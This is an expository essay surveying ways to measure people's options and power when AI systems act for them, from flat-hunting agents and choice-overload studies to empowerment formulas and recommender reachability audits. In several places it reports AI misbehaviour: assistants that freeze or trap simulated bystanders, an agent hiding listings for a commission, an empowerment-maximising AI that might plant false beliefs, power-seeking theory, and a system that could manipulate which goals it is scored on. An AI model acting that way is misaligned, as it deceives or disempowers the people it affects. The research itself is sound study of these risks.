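Any count that depends on preferences must also specify whose preferences to use. The person's own are the obvious choice, but they may be adaptive, changing to fit the options available. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education, and who then comes to prefer farming. If freedom is measured by counting his favourite options, the ban reduces his freedom under his old preferences but not under his new ones.

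Using reasonable preferences avoids this, but Costella notes that nobody agrees on which preferences are reasonable. Deriving them from a person's deeper values requires knowledge that even the person may lack. Costella would instead use the person's own preferences to judge whether choosing or rejecting an option lets them express what they care about.

For an audit of an AI system, the most practical list might be the preferences that a fair share of people in a similar position hold. This works less well if those people have all used the same assistant for years, because their preferences may have narrowed in the same way.

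### Combining number and quality

Foster reviews several ways of scoring the number and quality of options together. Suppose a person can rank every option that exists in some area of life, whether or not it is open to them. The quality of their option set, u, is the number of these options that they rank no higher than their best available one. The size of the set, c, is the number of options open to them. An analyst can average the two, as (u + c)/2. They can also compare sets by quality first and use size to break ties, or the reverse. More cautiously, they can rank one set above another only when quality and size agree, and otherwise leave the sets unranked.

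When a set's score is the average of its best option's quality (u) and its number of options (c), adding the same option to two sets can reverse their ranking. In Foster's example, one set has u = 7 and c = 3, so it scores 5, while another has u = 5 and c = 4 and scores 4.5. Adding an option with a quality of 8 to both raises the first score to 6 and the second to 6.5.

Foster's measure allows for uncertainty about what a person will want. One set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. This often leaves sets unranked, so Foster adds a count. An option counts, whether or not it is in the set, if the set contains something at least as good under each possible preference. If only one preference is possible, the score depends entirely on the set's best option. If every conceivable preference is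 possible, the score is the number of options in the set, which is Pattanaik and Xu's measure. Counting the options in a set therefore makes sense when an analyst has no idea what someone might want, but less sense the more the analyst knows.

### Three flats out of forty

Suppose an AI agent is looking for a flat for a tenant called Leila. Forty flats meet her requirements, and the agent shows her three. Two are almost identical flats in the same building, one slightly cheaper and the other slightly larger. The third is smaller than both, costs more and is further from her work.

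Some invented facts about the market make it possible to score her options:

- The 40 flats fall into 25 groups of similar ones.
- Nine of the 40 would be the first choice of some reasonable tenant, and these nine belong to seven groups. None of the three flats shown is among them.
- Leila would rank the best of the three sixth out of the 40, so it beats or ties with 35.
- For 12 of the 40, every reasonable tenant would find something at least as good among the three.

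| Rule | Three flats shown | All 40 flats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 3 | 40 |
| Dissimilar flats | 2 | 25 |
| Flats some reasonable tenant would choose from the set | 2 | 9 |
| Dissimilar flats some reasonable tenant would choose | 1 | 7 |
| Quality of Leila's favourite | 35 | 40 |
| Average of number and quality | 19 | 40 |
| Foster's count of effective options | 12 | 40 |

The agent has removed more than nine-tenths of Leila's options by the plain count, but it has kept seven-eighths of what she had if we judge by her favourite. The fourth rule shows most clearly what is wrong with the shortlist. Nobody would choose the third flat, and the other two are nearly the same, so Leila has one real option. Puppe and Xu's rule rates the shortlist even lower. Because it pools the two sets, the shortlist scores 0 and the original set scores 9.

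Which column applies depends on whether Leila could take any of the 37 hidden flats. If she can press a button and see every listing, the right-hand column describes her situation. If only the agent has access to the listings, or other tenants take the flats within hours, the left-hand column is closer.

Neither column works for every agent. Counting only the flats shown indicates a loss whenever an agent filters, even if it saved Leila from reading 37 listings she would have rejected. Counting every flat on the market indicates no loss, even if the agent hid those 37 because one landlord pays it a commission.

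Foster suggests a middle course, which is to give each option a degree of availability from 0 to 1 and add these up. If each hidden flat counts as 0.1, Leila has 3 + 3.7 = 6.7 options, and if each counts as 0.5, she has 21.5. Foster only conjectures that the three axioms would lead to a sum like this. A bigger problem is that most of the score now depends on a guess about the hidden flats. A researcher could replace the guess with evidence by asking similar tenants to search without the agent and recording how many of the 37 they find in time. If they typically find only one or two flats of any kind, the agent has probably given Leila more options than she would have had without it, even though it hides 37 flats.

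The scores also assume that Leila makes the final choice. Foster imagines a mortal enemy choosing from a person's menu, in which case a longer menu can only hurt that person. If an agent signs the lease itself, the number of flats it considered is a poor measure of Leila's power, even if the agent is not her enemy. Likewise, in collective decisions, a long menu is not much use to a person whose vote never affects the result.

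### Can more options make people worse off?

Even when people choose for themselves, a long list of options can be a burden. The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper tested this in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000) by setting up a tasting stand in a grocery store with either 24 jams or 6. Sixty percent of passing shoppers stopped at the large display, compared with 40 percent at the small one. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the small one.

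In another of their experiments, people who chose a chocolate from 30 rated their satisfaction with it 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who chose from 6 rated theirs 6.28. People who had no choice of chocolate were less satisfied than either group.

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. They measured the difference between large and small sets in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning people did worse with more options. The average was 0.02, well below the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

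An average near zero can hide real effects in both directions, and the results varied a great deal between experiments. In *Choice overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find out why. They found that overload depends on how hard the options are to compare, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are about what they want, and whether they mean to choose something or just browse. Once they accounted for these factors, larger sets reliably caused overload. Someone who has to find a flat in an unfamiliar city by Friday is much more likely to be overloaded than someone buying their usual jam.

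These experiments mostly measured satisfaction, regret and whether people chose anything. They are good evidence that more options do not always make people happier, which is another reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of options. But a shopper who walks away from 24 jams could have bought any of them, so their disappointment does not show that they had less freedom than a shopper offered six.

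Overload can still reduce what people are able to do. If Leila has 400 listings and cannot get through them before the good flats are gone, some of those flats were never options she could take. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure whether people with longer lists are less able to get what they are looking for, rather than ask how they feel about their choice.

People sometimes prefer fewer options. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which more than a quarter of participants wanted to remove tempting options, and another in which people valued a menu less than its best option alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that these participants chose their own menus, so overall they lost no freedom. Counting the flats on a screen would give the same result for Leila, who asks for three and can ask for more whenever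 she likes, as for a tenant whose agent will only ever show three.

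## Measuring which outcomes a person can bring about

Some researchers measure how far a person's actions affect what happens, or how reliably the person could attain various goals, because a count of options can't show whether choosing a different one changes anything. Suppose Leila's flat has a heating panel with five buttons. Four of them set the temperature to 16, 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and the fifth, marked "eco", also sets it to 16, so she has five actions but only four outcomes. If the landlord's AI later takes over the boiler and ignores the panel, she can still press any of the five buttons, but none of them will affect the heating.

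### Channel-capacity empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measure an agent's control using information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat an action as a message sent and what the agent later perceives as the message received. The more reliably someone could work out the action from its result, the more control the agent had. Their starting point is board games such as Othello, where a player with more available moves usually does better. Counting moves fails as a general measure of control because different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions.

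Mutual information measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so Klyubin and colleagues use the highest value that any mix of actions could produce. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel:

empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, p(A) is how often the agent chooses each sequence, S is what the agent perceives afterwards, and I is the mutual information between A and S.

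If Leila pressed her five buttons equally often, she would get 16 degrees two-fifths of the time, and the mutual information would be 1.92 bits. It reaches its maximum of 2 bits when all four temperatures are equally likely, which she could achieve by pressing "16" and "eco" an eighth of the time each and the other buttons a quarter of the time each. When every action has a definite result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, however many buttons there are. Here that is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI ignores the panel, the capacity is 0 bits.

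Using the best mix of actions matters more when many of them lead to the same state. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the agent chose evenly among them, the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits, because the outcome would almost always be the same. The capacity, which uses the best mix, is 1 bit, the correct value for an agent that can choose between two states.

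An analyst still has to decide which outcomes count as the same. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leads to the same page but feels different. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences the agent can perceive. They accept that they would credit an animal in total darkness for being able to produce a flash of light, whether or not the flash is useful.

In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the appeal of a measure that needs no list of tasks by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. They also warn that when an agent calculates its own empowerment, the result depends on how well it understands the world. *Active Inference* (2026) uses "objective empowerment" for the value based on how the world works and "subjective empowerment" for the value based on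 the agent's beliefs.

Objective and subjective empowerment differ greatly in Krueger's example of a remote control to the universe. Its owner has enormous objective empowerment. But an owner who has no idea what the buttons do expects the same range of results from each, so their subjective empowerment is zero. An auditor who calculated only objective empowerment would miss this.

### Averaging over possible rewards

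Channel capacity ignores whether the outcomes are worth having. Alexander Turner and colleagues took account of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which asks whether AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. A reward function gives each state of the world a number. For each reward function, Turner and colleagues take V\*, the total reward that a perfect planner could expect, with each step into the future discounted by a factor γ. Their measure, POWER, is an average over many reward functions:

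POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state s, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose the reward for each temperature is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the room stays at whichever temperature Leila picks. Her POWER is then the expected value of the highest of four random numbers, which is 4/5. If the panel offered only one temperature, her POWER would be 1/2.

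Critics object that the average depends on which reward functions go into it, and no set is obviously right. The average also depends on how the analyst describes the world. If the description of a state includes which button Leila pressed, reaching 16 degrees by pressing "eco" becomes a separate state with its own random reward, and her POWER rises to 5/6. If states include a full log of past actions, and every state offers the same number of choices, every state has the same POWER when rewards are random and independent.

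In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity. Random goals may be a poor guide to the goals an AI will have. This matters less when the aim is only to measure what people can do, but people's goals are not random either, and few people plan perfectly.

### Individual power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham replace the perfect planner with a model of how people actually behave. They list goals a person might have, each defined as a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The analyst estimates the person's capability for each goal, which is roughly the probability that they would attain it if they tried.

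A person's capability to reach a goal is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise, it is the average capability in the next state, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1 so that slower routes count for less. The average depends on how the person would pursue the goal, including any mistakes or wrong guesses about what the AI or other people will do.

Individual power combines the capabilities C₁ to Cₙ into a score in bits:

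individual power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

Heitzig and Potham recommend an exponent ζ of 2. The table shows both measures for Leila's panel, without the discount and with the four temperatures as her only possible goals.

| How the panel behaves | Channel capacity | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Every button works | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each button works half the time; otherwise the heating stays off | 1 bit | 0 bits |
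| The room is always at 16 degrees | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The AI picks one of the four temperatures at random | 0 bits | −2 bits |

If she is certain to attain each of four goals, the sum is 4 and the score is 2 bits. If she would attain each goal half the time, each contributes 0.5² = 0.25, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0 bits, the same as for one certain goal. This penalty for unreliability is heavy, and its size depends on the exponent. The same four half-reliable goals would score 1 bit with an exponent of 1, and −1 bit with an exponent of 3. Heitzig and Potham avoid negative scores in their version by requiring the list to always include a goal that already holds.

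They derive the formula from seven axioms. Four of these are fairly general:

1. The score depends on how attainable the goals are, regardless of which goals they are.
2. It rises continuously with each capability.
3. Goals on which two situations are equal do not affect how they rank.
4. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

Together, these axioms imply that the analyst must transform each capability in the same way, add up the results and perhaps transform the total. The other three axioms determine the transformations.

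The fifth axiom requires the score to rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the transformation has to curve upwards. The sixth requires two situations to keep their ranking when every capability is multiplied by the same discount. Only a power of C with an exponent above 1 satisfies both. The seventh requires the scores of two independent situations to add up, which a logarithm achieves. If Leila can set the heating in four ways and the lights in two, she can attain eight combinations. The base-2 logarithm of eight gives 3 bits, which is the sum of 2 bits for the heating and 1 bit for the lights.

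The axioms allow any exponent above 1, and Heitzig and Potham choose 2 for symmetry. A person who can attain any of k goals for certain scores log₂ k, and with an exponent of 2, a person for whom chance alone picks one of k equally likely outcomes scores −log₂ k. The choice of 2 is a convention and doesn't show how much people care about reliability.

The first axiom seems the most doubtful, because it gives the ability to heat a room to 22 degrees the same weight as the ability to leave the building. If every goal on the list is either certain or impossible, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so it has many of the same problems as the plain count. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting a goal into many variations distorts the score. They suggest making every possible state a goal, but then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world.

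The fifth axiom can also give odd results. Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of recovering from an illness and a 60 percent chance of keeping their job. If their chance of recovery falls to 20 percent and their chance of keeping the job rises to 90 percent, their individual power rises from −0.71 to −0.23 bits, though many people would not consider that a gain.

Individual power improves on channel capacity by modelling people's mistakes. In one common model, a person choosing from k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 3, someone with 3 options picks the right one 91 percent of the time, and their individual power is 1.3 bits. With 19 options they are right only 53 percent of the time, but their power rises to 2.4 bits, about the maximum for this β. With 100 options they are right 17 percent of the time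 and their power falls to 1.5 bits, whereas their channel capacity would be 6.6 bits. Individual power therefore reflects when too many options stop people getting what they want, and measuring it doesn't require asking them how they feel about the choice.

The score also includes what a person can do with an AI system's help. Tomas, who depends on his accounting assistant, might score nearly as high as Ines as long as the assistant works. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding to the model a small chance, at each step, that the AI stops working or turns against people. This would lower Tomas's score much more than Ines's.

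They want to give AI systems a goal, so they also work out how an AI that tried to increase human power would behave. It would often ask for confirmation before acting. It would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them attain their goals. Sharma and colleagues' definition counts leaving people with false beliefs as disempowering, so an AI could disempower people by that definition while their individual power rose.

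### Combining the scores of several people

A simple total would let large gains for powerful people hide losses for others. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the individual scores I₁ to Iₘ of m people as follows:

group power = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₘ))

The parameter ξ is always positive, and a higher value gives more protection to people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a group power of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is still 4 bits but group power falls to −0.09 bits.

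This formula also comes from axioms. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the score, and adding someone with unlimited power must leave it unchanged. With ξ = 2, if one of four people with 1 bit each loses that bit, no gain for the other three can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham combine scores over time and across uncertain futures in a similar way, giving more weight to periods and outcomes with little power.

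Each extra person adds a positive term to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower group power score. If a third person with 2 bits joins the first pair, the score drops from 1 bit to 0.42, although nobody has lost any power. The formula is therefore safer for tracking one group over time than for comparing groups of different sizes. It also leaves out what people can achieve only by acting together, although Heitzig and Potham note that an analyst could score the goals of groups in the same way.

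### Influence without attainment

Channel capacity and individual power give consistent results for a working panel, but *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) presents cases where they conflict completely.

In one case, a person has three steps in which to reach one of four goals. There is also a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. A robot decides whether the switches or the goals respond to the person. If the switches respond, the person can flip one or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the goals respond, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

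A robot trying to maximise channel capacity would choose the case where only the switches respond, leaving the person unable to attain anything on the list. Individual power gives the opposite ranking. It is 2 bits when the goals respond and minus infinity when only the switches do, because every capability is then zero.

The other case is an interface with crossed wires. The person has two possible goals and at first succeeds 90 percent of the time, whichever one they pursue. Someone then swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces the other. The person now never gets what they want, but an observer who knows about the swap can still tell from the result which goal they were pursuing.

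Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term "goal revelation" for the amount such an observer could learn, and here it is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap. Channel capacity does not change either. By that measure the person still has full influence, and in a sense they do, because anyone who noticed the swap could press the other button. How much power the person has lost depends on whether they would notice, which an analyst cannot learn by inspecting the interface.

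Goal revelation is still useful for detecting disempowerment, because it falls to zero when people's goals make no difference to what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it never exceeds channel capacity and never falls below a minimum that depends on individual power. To get the minimum, they imagine an observer who guesses the person's goal by checking which goal came true. If the list has N equally likely goals, no two of which can come true together, the observer is right with a probability of at least p = 2^(individual power)/N. If p is above 1/N, goal revelation is at least

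log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For the two-goal interface before the swap, with an exponent of 1, this minimum is 0.53 bits. So high individual power guarantees some revelation and some influence, but neither of those guarantees any power to attain goals.

The researchers also tested how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal and the person always chose the best action, which ruled out both irrelevant switches and crossed wires. Channel capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the guaranteed minimum 0.274.

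The rankings were similar but far from identical. The same state ranked highest on channel capacity and goal revelation in 57.8 percent of environments, and on goal revelation and the minimum in 41.8 percent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 percent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The state with the highest minimum was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, and real environments have far more of both.

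### A monitor for interaction logs

Individual power depends on what a person would do if they had other goals, which logs do not record. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that needs only two averages from the logs of a deployed system. P is the share of interactions in which users got what they were trying to get. K is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfied, whether or not the user wanted them. With N goals on the list, q = K/N is how often a goal would come true by chance. Goal revelation is then at least

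P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Suppose an accounting assistant can do eight kinds of task and completes an average of one per session, so q is 1/8. If users get the task they wanted in 90 percent of sessions, the monitor gives 2.25 bits. If a later update makes the assistant do the wrong task more often and the success rate falls to 60 percent, the figure drops to 0.91 bits. The monitor would detect this loss even if users kept giving the assistant five stars.

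The figure must be read alongside the success rate. If users never got the task they wanted, the monitor would still give 0.19 bits, because an analyst can also infer something about users' goals from consistent failure. Someone must label what each user was trying to do, and the result depends on the list of goals and on how the analyst divides the log into interactions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this score, since that would corrupt the measurement.

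A harder problem is that logs contain only the goals people still pursue. If Tomas has given up trying to export his records, the logs contain no failed exports from him, and the success rate may rise. An analyst could partly correct for this by asking test users to attempt every task on the list, including those ordinary users no longer try. The formula also assumes that all the goals on the list are equally common.

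### Assistants trained to empower people

Developers have already trained AI assistants to increase human empowerment, using approximations of the information measures rather than individual power. A common choice is effective empowerment, the mutual information between what a person does and what happens later, given how they actually behave. This is easier to estimate than channel capacity because it doesn't require a search for the best mix of actions. Because it depends on behaviour, though, someone who could choose among many outcomes but always wants the same one has an effective empowerment of zero.

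Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. These assistants often write a long block of code that includes a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. Routine code is easy to predict, so typing it gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out. Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant to write the predictable part and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

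Their training data came from 4,138 programming problems, each with an attempted solution by an AI model standing in for a human. They cut each solution at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the text after the cut was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The method required no user ratings or guesses about users' goals.

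In tests on 554 new problems, with an AI model again playing the programmer, the success rate was on average 192 percent higher than with an assistant trained on the same solutions in the ordinary way. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people worked on a coding problem, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The comparison assistant was the untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions.

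| | Trained to empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average number of suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants preferred an assistant that interrupted less, which is a measure of satisfaction, and they kept more of what it wrote, which is a measure of behaviour. But Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether people could build a wider range of programs with the assistant, or whether they could do more or less without it afterwards. Shorter suggestions may also be easier to accept, whether or not they increase the programmer's power.

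The training method relies on predictability, which gives only an upper limit on effective empowerment, because text can be hard to predict and still make no difference. A programmer's choice of variable name is one example. An assistant that left all such names to the programmer would be offering choices similar to the seven irrelevant switches.

### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that empowers its user may disempower other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for other staff to organise their own work.

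They define bystander disempowerment as a drop in the bystander's effective empowerment compared with what it would be under a reference assistant, which acted at random in their experiments. They add up the scores over a whole episode, so small repeated losses count. The comparison can detect a loss when every location remains reachable but the bystander's own actions no longer determine where they end up.

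Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated 5-by-5 grids, where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own targets and boxes could block the way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind received a reward for protecting the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power, with 100 layouts for each level of ability.

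| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stayed on the bystander's target or blocked a narrow passage. In other layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed them, because the user had nothing to gain from it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander sometimes did so whenever the user was nearby.

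The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to stop the bystander. That would explain why the power to freeze people had a large effect on the goal-inferring assistant but little on the other.

These percentages measure how often the bystander lost power, not how much. Any drop counts under the paper's definition, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would still score 50 percent. The 96 percent figure is therefore much stronger evidence of a systematic effect than the others. The simulated bystanders also never adapted to the assistant, while real people might complain or book their meeting rooms earlier.

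One remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. In a further test, Yang and colleagues found 106 layouts where the assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Training it on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their targets less often, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person. In a real office, the assistant would also need to know what every bystander could do.

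### What a real deployment cannot yet supply

To calculate individual power for the users of a general-purpose assistant, a developer would need three things that nobody has in adequate form.

The first is a world model, which predicts what follows from each action. In a grid of 25 squares, the simulation provides these predictions. For someone using an assistant to look for work, the model would have to cover employers, other applicants and how all of them react to AI. Heitzig and Potham worry that developers might end up with "convenient" but inaccurate models. A model that wrongly predicts that employers read every application would count many options that jobseekers don't have.

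The developer also needs a list of possible goals. A short list may leave out goals that people are becoming less able to reach, while a very long one may consist mostly of goals nobody cares about. Asking current users helps, but their answers may reflect adaptive preferences. The AI can't safely choose the list either, because a system rewarded for individual power could manipulate which goals count, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out.

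The last requirement is a model of what people would do to pursue goals they may not have now. If the model assumes that people are perfectly rational, the driver who can no longer find the way unaided will seem as capable as before. If it is based on past behaviour, it will contain little information about goals that people have never pursued.

Researchers could avoid some of this modelling by testing people directly. They could give volunteers randomly chosen goals and record how often the volunteers succeed with and without the AI to estimate their capability. This would be slow, and practical only for a modest number of goals that people can attempt in a short time. Calculating capability from a model is more realistic for narrower systems, such as recommender systems, where the software largely determines how each user's actions change what they are offered next.

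## What users of a recommender system can reach

A recommender system predicts what each user will like and picks what to show them from a catalogue too large to browse. Suppose a film service recommends one film at a time and shows Leila only comedies. An auditor can't tell from her viewing history whether this is a problem, because she may love comedies or she may have no way of getting the service to offer anything else. To find out, the auditor can work out what the service would recommend if she behaved differently.

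*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) turned this idea into an audit. It defines a film as reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would lead the system to recommend it. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) extended the definition to systems that choose partly at random, for which reachability is a probability. Reachability is a structural measure that an auditor calculates from the software, without a theory of what the user wants or is likely to do.

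### How the audit works

The auditor starts by listing the actions the interface allows the user to take. Leila might be able to change her old ratings, rate any new film, or rate only the next few films the service shows her.

The next step is to work out how each action would change the scoring model, which gives every film a score for every user. In a matrix factorisation model, each film and each user has a short list of numbers, and the model computes the score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. When Leila rates a film, the model adjusts her list. A neighbourhood model instead scores a film by how Leila rated the films most similar to it.

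The auditor then applies the selection rule, which turns scores into recommendations. The simplest rule always shows the film with the highest score. Others leave something to chance. Curmei and colleagues mostly study the soft-max rule, in which film i has the probability

P(i) = e^(βsᵢ) / (sum of e^(βsⱼ) over all candidate films j)

Here sᵢ is the film's score, and a higher β makes the choice less random.

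Finally, the auditor searches for the action that gives the target film its best chance. For a user u and an item i, maximum reachability is

ρ\*(u, i) = max over actions a in A(u) of P(the system recommends i to u after a)

where A(u) contains all the actions open to the user. In many common models, the scores change in direct proportion to the ratings. The search is then a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve without getting stuck on a second-best answer.

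An audit produces one number for every pair of user and item, and Curmei and colleagues summarise these in two ways. Discovery describes a user's position. It is the share of candidate items whose probability is above some threshold t:

D(u) = (number of candidate items i with ρ(u, i) > t) / (number of candidate items)

A natural threshold is the probability each item would have if the system picked completely at random. Availability describes an item's position. It is the item's average probability across the users who could receive it:

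A(i) = (sum of ρ(u, i) over those users) / (number of those users)

The auditor can calculate both with ρ\*, which gives the best case, or with the probabilities that apply if users do nothing special. The gap between the two results shows how much users could change by acting.

### A recommender that is 10 percent random

Suppose Leila's service has 101 candidate films. Nine times out of ten it shows her the film with the highest score, and otherwise it picks at random from the other 100. If some set of ratings would bring a film to the top of her list, its maximum reachability is 0.9. If no set of ratings would, its maximum reachability is 0.1/100 = 0.001.

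The threshold for discovery is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so only films that can reach the top pass it. If Leila could bring 40 of the films to the top, her discovery score is 40/101, or about 0.40. Before she does anything, only the current top film passes, and her score is about 0.01. If a quarter of users could bring a particular film to the top, its best-case availability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.001, or about 0.23.

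Curmei and colleagues also calculate "lift", a film's maximum reachability divided by its probability of being recommended if the user does nothing special. If Leila could bring a film to the top but it is not there now, its lift is 0.9/0.001 = 900. A film she cannot bring to the top has a lift of 1, because nothing she does changes that probability.

Lift is useful because random recommendations can give people access without giving them control. If the service picked at random half the time, each unreachable film would have a 0.005 probability of being recommended, five times as much as before. Leila would see a wider range of films but have no more say over which ones, and the highest probability she could give a film she wanted would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

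### Why some films can never come first

A recommender system may never recommend a particular film to Leila, however many similar films she rates highly. Suppose a small matrix factorisation model describes each film by a single number, and there are three films at −1, 0.2 and 1. The model also describes Leila's taste by a single number, and a film's score is the product of the two. The film at 1 scores highest if her taste is positive, and the film at −1 scores highest if it is negative, so the film at 0.2 never comes first, even if it is her favourite.

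The same thing happens in models with more numbers per film. Dean and colleagues prove that when the system shows only the top film, only the films at the corners of the whole collection can come first. Any film that lies between others always ranks below one of them. The model has too few dimensions to rank the films in between first for anyone, even though developers didn't choose to exclude them and no rule blocks them.

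A system can avoid this without making its predictions worse. Curmei and colleagues prove it by adding one more number to each film's description. In the example, the film at 0.2 gets a second number of 0.98 and the other two get 0, which places all three the same distance from the centre. Everyone's taste starts with a second number of 0, so the predicted scores stay the same. If Leila's ratings then move her taste to (0.2, 0.98), the films score −0.2, 1 and 0.2, and the middle one comes first.

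The proof assumes that Leila can rate enough sufficiently different films (at least one more than the number of dimensions in the original model) and can give them ratings of any size. It also covers only the predictions made before she acts, so it shows that a system can be accurate without putting films out of reach, but not that its predictions will be equally good after users start steering. Of the two models that Curmei and colleagues tested on film ratings, the more accurate one also gave users more control on average.

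### What the audits found

Dean and colleagues audited matrix factorisation models trained on MovieLens 10M, a public set of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 people. The models represented each film with between 16 and 512 numbers. For each model, they measured the share of films that at least one user could reach. For users who had seen fewer than 100 films, this share was about 60 percent in the smallest model and 99 percent in the largest. These are lower bounds, because the test covered only one way of reaching each film. Films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If a system never recommends these films, few people will rate them, and they may become even harder to reach in later versions of the model.

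A film that some users can reach may be out of reach for others. A smaller test covered 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit all their ratings, those with long histories reached the most films in the large models, but those with short histories reached more in the small ones. Users also reached more films in the small models when they could only rate five new films. A larger model can recommend more films to at least some users, but each user needs to change more ratings to reach them. A developer who moves to a larger model without adding controls could therefore make more films available overall while leaving many users with less choice.

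Curmei and colleagues used three datasets: a smaller MovieLens set with 6,040 users and 3,706 films, listening records for 20,109 artists on the music site LastFM, and clicks on 247 categories of Microsoft news. On the film data, they compared matrix factorisation with a neighbourhood model. When users did nothing special, both models were much more likely to recommend films with high average ratings. The rank correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of being recommended was 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the neighbourhood model, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the best case, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but only to 0.94 for the neighbourhood model. Users could therefore partly offset the bias towards highly rated films under matrix factorisation, but hardly at all under the neighbourhood model.

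The kind of action also mattered. In the neighbourhood model, rating the next films on the list had little effect because the films were similar and each rating affected only films like them. If Leila's service worked this way and let her rate only what it showed her, she could rate comedies for years without ever getting a thriller. Editing old ratings gave users the most control.

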